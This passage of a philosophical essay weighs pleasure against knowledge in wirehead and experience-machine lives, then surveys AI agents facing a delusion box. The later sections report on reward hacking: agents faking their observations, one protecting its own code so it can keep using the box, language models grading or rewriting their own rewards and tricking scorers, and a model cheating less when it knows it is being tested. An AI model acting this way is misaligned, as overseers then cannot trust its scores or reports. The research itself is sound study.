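| Ordinary life | 130 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 3rd |
| Experience-machine life | 42 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 5th |
| The same life lived in reality | 150 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 2nd |
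| Bare wirehead | 100 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 6th |
| Informed wirehead | 124 | 21.2 | 3.9 | 2 | 4th |
| Wired scholar | 220 | 33.2 | 18.2 | 110 | 1st |

With these settings, valuing knowledge separately puts the ordinary life above the machine life and both ignorant wireheads. But the wired scholar ranks first under every rule.

### Filling a wirehead's memory

An engineer could therefore keep the electrode and also supply the required knowledge. If every truth counts equally, that knowledge could come from a telephone directory. Suppose 1,000 entries make up one unit of knowledge. Memorizing 8,000 entries would take the informed wirehead from 2 units to 10, and she would then score as well as the wired scholar on all five rules.

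Pluralists can reply that only significant truths count, but a wirehead may be able to satisfy a measure of significance with little effort too. On Hurka's measure, the basic laws of physics have great value, and they fit on a few pages. Merely storing them would not give a wirehead their full value, but an engineer could add a little reasoning to the wirehead's daily routine.

Kraut thinks that searching for understanding can be good for us even when it fails. Aristotle explained living things by permanent species and an unmoved mover, so on Kraut's view he did not really *know* biology, yet he used his time well in studying it. Loading a directory into a wirehead's memory could not supply this good, because it comes from the search. But this also means that the good does not depend on accurate knowledge. If Aristotle's mistaken biology was worth pursuing, a curious person in an experience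 machine may have just as much of this good as a scientist outside.

### Whether the wired scholar is a problem

The wired scholar knows as much worth knowing as the ordinary person and has ten times the pleasure. If the values of pleasure and knowledge are simply added, she leads by 90 points whatever weight knowledge has, because their knowledge is equal. Limiting how much pleasure can count reduces her lead to about 8 points. If knowledge has lexical priority, she still ranks higher, because the two lives tie on knowledge and hers has more pleasure.

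Someone whose only complaint about wireheading was ignorance should accept this. One of Hurka's examples supports accepting it, although he uses the example for another purpose. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money. Woods enjoys walking down the fairways in the sunshine and has many other pleasures, but he would enjoy the walk just as much if he were counting blades of grass. Hurka still thinks this life is significantly better than one with the same pleasures in which Woods counts grass instead. Excellence can improve a life even when the pleasure in it comes from something else. By the same reasoning, the scholar's knowledge of physics is worth having even though her bliss comes from an electric current.

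Hurka agrees that Woods's life lacks something, namely pleasure in golf for its own sake. Reading poetry while enjoying a piece of chocolate is different from enjoying the poetry. The scholar is like the reader with the chocolate, since she has pleasure and knowledge at the same time but takes no pleasure in what she knows.

Derek Parfit suggested, much as Kagan does, that pleasure and goods such as knowledge might each have little or no value without the other. Hurka finds this too severe, as his view of Woods suggests. A more moderate theory gives each some value on its own and adds extra value when someone enjoys what they know.

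Suppose that 4 of the ordinary person's 10 units are pleasure in what they know, and that each of these units gets a bonus *w*. Under simple addition, the ordinary life is better than the scholar's only if 4*w* is more than 90, so *w* must be more than 22.5. If pleasure has a limit, a bonus of just over 2 is enough. A pluralist who wants to rank the scholar below the ordinary person is therefore much better off combining the bonus with a limit on pleasure than using the bonus alone.

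The bonus depends on Moore's principle about wholes. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on that principle, and Hurka suspects theories like Parfit's may not need it. Hurka thinks delight in knowledge is already good as a fitting response, even in someone who wrongly believes they have the knowledge, as Aristotle did with the laws of motion. We could then simply add the value of the delight to the value of the knowledge. The scholar would lack the delight on either account.

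Stimulation that made her ecstatic about each theorem might supply the required pleasure. But Hurka reports that Kagan also requires the good thing itself to cause the pleasure. A device that kept her delighted whether or not she understood the theorem would fail this requirement. A device that delighted her only when she understood it would pass, but her pleasure would then depend on what happens, much as an enthusiastic mathematician's does. It is hard to see what would be wrong with her life other than the use of the device.

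A life of pleasure in theorems would still lack fitting pain. For Hurka, a negative attitude can suit its object, as when someone regrets a failure or feels compassion for a person who is hurt. A scholar in constant bliss could learn that twenty years of her work rested on a mistake, or that a colleague had died, and feel as wonderful as before, even though she knew exactly what had happened. Many people would find this disturbing, and it may be part of why nearly half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents refused the pill.

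The wired scholar is therefore a problem for pluralists only if they care about more than pleasure and knowledge. If they also value emotions that suit the facts, friendships or action in the world, they have to add these to the theory as goods and weight them. Under simple addition, the new goods together must be worth at least 90 points more in the ordinary life than in hers.

### A hundred wireheads for each person

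The comparisons so far have been between single lives, but the resources for one ordinary life can sustain 100 wireheads. With limited pleasure and *k* = 1.5, the ordinary life scores 25 and each informed wirehead scores about 21.2, so the hundred wireheads score about 2,118 in total. The limit keeps extra pleasure from adding much value to any one life, but creating more minds still increases the total.

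Giving knowledge more weight makes this worse. The hundred informed wireheads have 200 units of knowledge in total and the ordinary person has 10, so each increase of 1 in *k* adds 200 points to the wireheads' score and 10 to the ordinary person's. If we add scores across people, the wireheads win by about 392 to 10 on the balancing rule and by 200 to 20 on the rule that requires a minimum of knowledge. They win even under lexical priority if we compare total knowledge. A hundred bare wireheads would lose on these last three rules, but teaching them a couple of facts would take little effort.

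If there is a limit on how much pleasure can add to the value of each life, total value also depends on where one mind ends and another begins. A computer running a single mind with 10,000 units of pleasure produces just under 20 points of value. If it runs 100 minds with 100 units each, the same total pleasure is worth about 1,818 points. Pummer thinks limits on how much goods can contribute to a life lead to a further kind of hypersensitivity, to how we individuate lives.

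This resembles the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius states it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare. The trade here is easier to accept because 21 is not far below 25, so even people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion might accept a small loss in quality for a hundredfold gain in numbers.

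Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposes that an additional person adds more value when the population is small than when it is large. Suppose that each life counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. A hundred informed wireheads then score about 212 together, far more than one ordinary person's 25. But a hundred ordinary people score almost 250, while the 10,000 wireheads who could replace them still score only about 212. Once there are resources for 18 or more ordinary lives, those lives, which are individually better, have the higher total.

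That discount is far too steep for the real world, because after some hundred billion earlier human lives, a happy child born today would add practically nothing. Stefánsson and a co-author examine two leading theories on which the value of an added life varies with population size. They find that if these theories satisfy even a very weak claim about the value of adding people, then given realistic past and future populations, they give almost the same results as simply adding up welfare. The number of wireheads would then matter nearly as much as it does under addition.

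Whether averaging avoids the problem depends on who else exists. If no one else does, averaging favors the one ordinary person, because 25 is higher than 21.2. But suppose a million people already exist elsewhere, with an average score of 20. Adding the ordinary person would then raise the overall average by about 5 millionths of a point, while adding a hundred informed wireheads would raise it by about 118 millionths. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when enough people exist whatever we do, a wide range of theories that don't simply add up value come to agree with some theory that does.

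Forethought makes a related point about theories that limit the total value of the universe. The universe may contain so many other civilizations that humanity could change that total only slightly. Within so small a range, value rises almost linearly, so doubling the number of wireheads would nearly double the value they add.

Setting a critical level, a score that a life must exceed before its existence makes the world better, does exclude the hundred wireheads. If the level is 22, an ordinary life adds 3 and an informed wirehead subtracts about 0.8, so the hundred make the world worse by about 82. If pleasure is limited as before, stronger currents could never bring an informed wirehead's score above 23, so a level of 23 would exclude her however strong the current.

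The drawback is that many people who are glad to be alive would make the world worse by existing. Someone with the ordinary person's pleasure but only 7 units of knowledge would score 20.5, which is below the level, and so would lower the world's value. Giving knowledge more weight would widen the gap between ordinary people and informed wireheads, but also the gap between ordinary people and happy people who know less. Wired scholars would still score well above the level.

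### Letting a few people know things

If knowledge makes the world better only because somebody has it, each truth counts once, however many people know it. Suppose that ten people could learn everything that a hundred ordinary people know between them, and that the resources for the other ninety could sustain 9,000 bare wireheads. Replacing the ninety with wireheads would leave the amount of knowledge unchanged and raise total pleasure from 1,000 units to 900,100. The new population would then be better however much weight knowledge received, even if it had lexical priority, since pleasure decides a tie.

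Hurka's *Value Theory* attributes to Nietzsche the view that a society's value depends mainly or entirely on the achievements of its few most excellent members. On this view, everyone else should work to improve the lives of those few. Wireheads could not do that work, but if machines could, the view would give little reason against wiring everyone else. Limiting how much pleasure can count across the whole world, rather than within each life, would mean that the 9,000 wireheads added almost no value, but also that another person's happiness hardly mattered in a world that already contained many happy people.

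If knowledge is instead good *for* each person who has it, the wireheads' ignorance lowers their welfare. With a critical level, that would be a reason not to create them. Without one, each of the 9,000 wireheads is worse off for being ignorant but still has positive welfare, so their lives still add to the total.

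## Artificial agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

Pluralist theories rank lives regardless of who arranged them. Computer scientists have studied a related question about choice. They ask whether an agent that could rewrite its own inputs would do so, and whether it would matter if the agent sought knowledge instead of reward. Because they specify exactly what each agent maximizes, they can often work out what it would do.

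### The delusion box and four agents

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealized agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation from its environment. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history *h*. The agent treats the environment as an unknown computer program. It gives every possible program a prior probability, and each observation then rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The total prior probability of the programs that still fit is *ρ*(*h*). No computer could run such an agent exactly, but it shows the limit that very capable agents might approach.

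A utility function *u* gives each history a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For each action *a*, it considers every observation *o* that might follow and weights the result by its probability:

value of *a* = Σ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) × value of *hao*.

The value of a history is its utility, weighted by how far in the future it is, plus the value of the best next action.

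The delusion box can alter the agent's observations of the world before they reach the agent. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which determines how the box alters the observation. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would reprogram it.

| Agent | Utility in words | Utility in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | *u*(*h*) = *r*ₜ |
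| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its observations show that it has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | *u*(*h*) = *g*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | *u*(*h*) = 1 if *ô*ₜ = *o*ₜ, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge seeker | Higher when fewer of the programs it once thought possible still fit | *u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*) |

The agents also differ in how they weigh the future. The reward seeker and the prediction seeker weigh a fixed number of future steps equally. The goal seeker halves the value of success for each step of delay, and the knowledge seeker counts only how much it will know a fixed number of steps ahead.

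### Why three of them use the box

Let *P* be the reward seeker's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. It can program the box to show a constant reward of 1. Its expected reward per step is then

more than *P* × 1, if it uses the box;

less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, if it doesn't.

Both bounds are biased against using the box, because they assume that if there is no box, trying to use one earns no reward and ignoring it earns the maximum. Even so, using the box is the better choice once *P* is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), so the agent will use it by then at the latest. That threshold is about 0.67 if the average reward outside is 0.5, and about 0.91 if it is 0.9. An agent that already earns high rewards needs to be more confident that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make it as confident as necessary.

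The reward is only one part of what this agent observes, and the agent can alter it without altering the rest. It therefore ends up with the highest possible reward and an accurate view of the world, rather like the wired scholar.

The goal seeker has to fake more, because its utility depends on everything it observes. Suppose it could fake the observations that count as success in two steps, but really succeeding would take five. If *P* is the probability it assigns to the box existing, faking is worth more than *P* × 1/4 and real success is worth less than 1/32. The agent will therefore use the box once it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the box exists. It can be less sure of this when the goal is much harder to reach than to fake.

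The prediction seeker uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so the agent makes about ten mistakes in an environment with a prior probability of one in a thousand. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than it would learning everything about the world behind it. Once the agent believes the box exists, it can program the box to give a constant output and never be wrong again.

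Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can get the maximum reward at every step from the box, so it only has to protect the code that makes it keep using the box.

### Why the knowledge seeker looks outside

The knowledge seeker gains very little from an observation it programmed itself. Any environment with a delusion box would have produced the same observation, so it can't help the agent tell these environments apart. Suppose all environments with a box have a total prior probability of 0.2, and the true one has 0.001. The agent's utility can't rise above −0.2 however long it watches the output of its own program, but its utility could approach −0.001 if it explored the world behind the box.

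In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. It can easily fake rewards, though, by introducing them itself.

In the original paper, Ring and Orseau argue that the best knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It might still try the box to find out how it works. Their argument is strictly about an agent that already knows which environment it is in and plans accordingly, but they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They call their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments", because they haven't rigorously proved all the claims.

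The prediction seeker differs from the knowledge seeker much as avoiding error differs from knowing a lot. The bare wirehead has no false beliefs about the world, and the prediction seeker makes no mistakes once it has blinded itself. An agent that valued accuracy only as the avoidance of error would have a reason to enter the box.

### Noise that looks like information

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that an agent of this kind explores its world optimally in the long run. The proof assumes a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results. In a world with randomness, Orseau says in the MIRI interview, the agent might watch a detuned television forever, because it would keep seeing patterns it hadn't predicted and treat each one as a discovery.

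The problem is that an agent can be surprised by an outcome without learning anything from it. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, each outcome of a toss has a probability of one half and carries −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of surprise, but the agent learns nothing about the coin. If the agent instead knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, but it also removes 1 bit of uncertainty because it reveals which coin it is. Further tosses carry no surprise and remove no uncertainty.

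Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent that seeks

information gain = uncertainty before an observation − uncertainty after it,

where the uncertainty is about which environment the agent is in. They showed that this agent does not count noise as information and avoids traps from which it could never escape. It also learns to predict what would happen if it did things that it never does. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seeking surprise and seeking information gain come to the same thing in deterministic worlds, as they do for the two-headed coin.

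In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2017) tested both kinds of agent in a small simulated maze with a source of random noise next to the starting point. The agents that sought surprise stayed and watched the noise, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it and explored the maze.

### Caring about the world behind the signal

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that knowledge seekers have "very specialized" aims, whereas people will want to build agents for many other purposes. Hibbard proposes that an agent learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model. For example, someone who cares about their dogs can be happy that the dogs are resting in the kitchen, even without seeing or hearing them. The same person has a reason to avoid delusions that would prevent them from knowing how the dogs were.

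In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three switches and the agent can see only two of them. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly reports the position of the hidden switch. The switches follow a pattern, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them deviates from it. The agent could overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because it would then gradually lose track of the hidden switch.

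This agent needs accurate information only as a means, much as a hedonist does, but that need is enough to keep it out of the box. Hibbard shows this for particular examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent's reason to keep watching also depends on the 1 per cent chance. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern could calculate the positions of the switches without looking.

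Hibbard's approach requires designers to say in advance which features of the world matter. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the convenience of training an agent with rewards, but has the agent treat each reward as evidence about what its designers value. The danger is that the agent will tamper with this evidence.

Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks it two-thirds likely that its designers value losing at −1, and one-third likely that they value it at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The expected value of losing is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But if it loses and also sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, it becomes convinced by the false report that its designers wanted it to lose, and by its updated beliefs losing is worth 1.

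Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing the agent to take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the rewards it would then observe match those implied by its current beliefs about its designers' values. Rigging the sensor to read 1 violates this constraint, because the agent would be certain to observe a 1 but thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves a 1. They prove that an agent under this constraint has no incentive to wirehead. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to give a realistic agent beliefs that satisfy the proof's assumptions.

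Current language models can learn to tamper with their rewards when training makes it easy. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small models set their own rewards by grading their own work. On a summarizing task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, describes an earlier experiment in which models rewrote the code for their own rewards, but in fewer than 1 per cent of trials and after artificial training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever it believes its grader prefers, which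 is a less direct sign of reward-seeking. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, reports that the average shift rose from 33 to 86 per cent in a model trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports a less artificial case from July 2026, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to trick the program that scored them. Newer models may cheat less. In tests by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts, against about 30 per cent for the next best model. But in one environment its rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that this was a test of behaviour, so low rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

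### An agent that seeks both

A pluralist might design an agent that seeks both reward and knowledge. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at each step in the box but learns nothing there. Outside, it gets a reward of 0.5 at each step plus the information it gains, which starts at 2 and halves with each step.

| Step | Value outside | Value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 |
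| 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 |

The two options tie at the third step, and the box scores higher from the fourth onward. Doubling the weight on knowledge delays the switch to the box by one step, and multiplying it by 1,024 delays the switch by ten. However large the weight, the gain in knowledge eventually becomes too small to make up for the lower reward.

Something similar happened to an agent in Aslanides's maze that sought only information. In one version, the only thing it didn't know was the location of a dispenser. Once it found the dispenser, every action was worth the same to it, and it wandered at random. If a delusion box had then offered it even a slight reward that it cared about, it would have had no reason to refuse.

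The mixed agent enters the box because it values *gaining* knowledge, whereas pluralists usually value *having* it. Suppose instead that the agent gets value at every step for all the knowledge it has so far, and that it keeps this knowledge in the box. Each discovery then adds value at every remaining step of its life. With 100 steps to live, the agent would explore for nine and spend the other 91 in the box. If the box erased its memory, it would never enter after the first step, because it would give up at least 2 units of knowledge for an extra 0.5 of reward. So valuing the possession of knowledge gives this agent a lasting reason to avoid wireheading that erases its knowledge, but not wireheading that lets it keep what it knows.

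The agent might not need to explore first. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. If the mixed agent did the same, it would get 1 plus the information gain at every step, which is always 0.5 more than without the box. It would therefore use the box from the start and explore just as much as it would without it.

An agent can also combine the two aims by alternating between them. Aslanides describes an agent devised by Tor Lattimore that normally maximizes reward but explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which shrinks towards zero over time. Such an agent could keep leaving the box to look for smaller and smaller discoveries, but it would go back in between explorations.

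### From agents to theories of value

These agents need not feel anything, so for a hedonist a universe of delusion boxes could be worthless even if every agent in it had the maximum reward. In these models, "utility" means whatever the agent maximizes, which need not be good for the agent or for anyone else. The choices of the reward seeker and the knowledge seeker are therefore no evidence about whether wireheading is good or bad.

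The models are more useful for showing which values direct stimulation can satisfy. It can satisfy a desire for reward, or for never being wrong, but it can't satisfy a desire to learn something new if the agent has to supply the information itself. This limit depends on who programs the box. If an engineer loads a telephone directory into a wirehead's memory, the wirehead gains new facts, so the argument that knowledge can't be faked doesn't apply.

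It doesn't apply to Nozick's machine either. Polly didn't write her illusion, so she can't predict what will happen in it. A knowledge seeker in her place would have plenty to investigate, because for such an agent the environment is whatever produces its observations. It could learn to predict her imaginary husband very well, and the fact that he was imaginary wouldn't matter to its goal. A knowledge seeker also doesn't distinguish important truths from trivial ones, except by how much uncertainty they remove. It would count the blades of grass on a lawn rather than read Newton if counting removed more uncertainty.

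Agents that care about the world itself come closer to what most critics of the experience machine want. Everitt and Hutter say that a reward seeker would enter Nozick's machine, but an agent whose utility depended on the state of the world would not. They also warn that some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion. An agent could also have a perfectly accurate picture of the world and value nothing in it except people's pleasure. It would use electrodes to give everyone else pleasure but leave its own sensors alone, because it would need them to check that the electrodes were working.
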